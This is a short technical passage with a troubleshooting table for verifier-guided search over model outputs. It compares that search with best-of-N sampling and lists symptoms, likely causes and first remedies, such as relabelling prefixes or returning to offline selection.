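Before retraining a verifier or changing the search, a user should compare the current search with best-of-N using the same amount of compute. If best-of-N does as well, offline selection is the simpler choice. The table lists suggested starting points for when the search underperforms.

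| Observed symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier ranks finished solutions well, but its scores barely match success rates on early prefixes | Training covered only finished solutions | Return to offline selection, or retrain on prefixes |
| Scores match success rates for one generator but not for another | The labels reflect the first generator's abilities | Relabel prefixes with completions from the generator in use |
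| The beam soon contains only continuations of one opening | Scores favour prefixes that were already ahead | Add a score for progress, or run several smaller searches separately |
| Coverage is lower than with repeated sampling at equal cost | Early selections discard good prefixes | Select less often, or keep more prefixes |
| A prefix's score often drops soon after the search keeps it | The verifier detects errors late, or the search exploits its mistakes | Use longer blocks, or allow backtracking if steps can be undone |
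| Accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows | The search exploits the verifier's mistakes | Use fewer candidates, then retrain on text from the search |
| The final candidates include correct answers, but the search returns a wrong one | The final selection is weak | Use a weighted vote or a separate outcome verifier |
| No verifier exists for individual steps | Step labels are missing or too expensive | Let a larger model answer directly; if that isn't possible, score finished solutions |
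| The search is no better than best-of-N at equal cost | Guidance adds too little on these problems | Return to offline selection |
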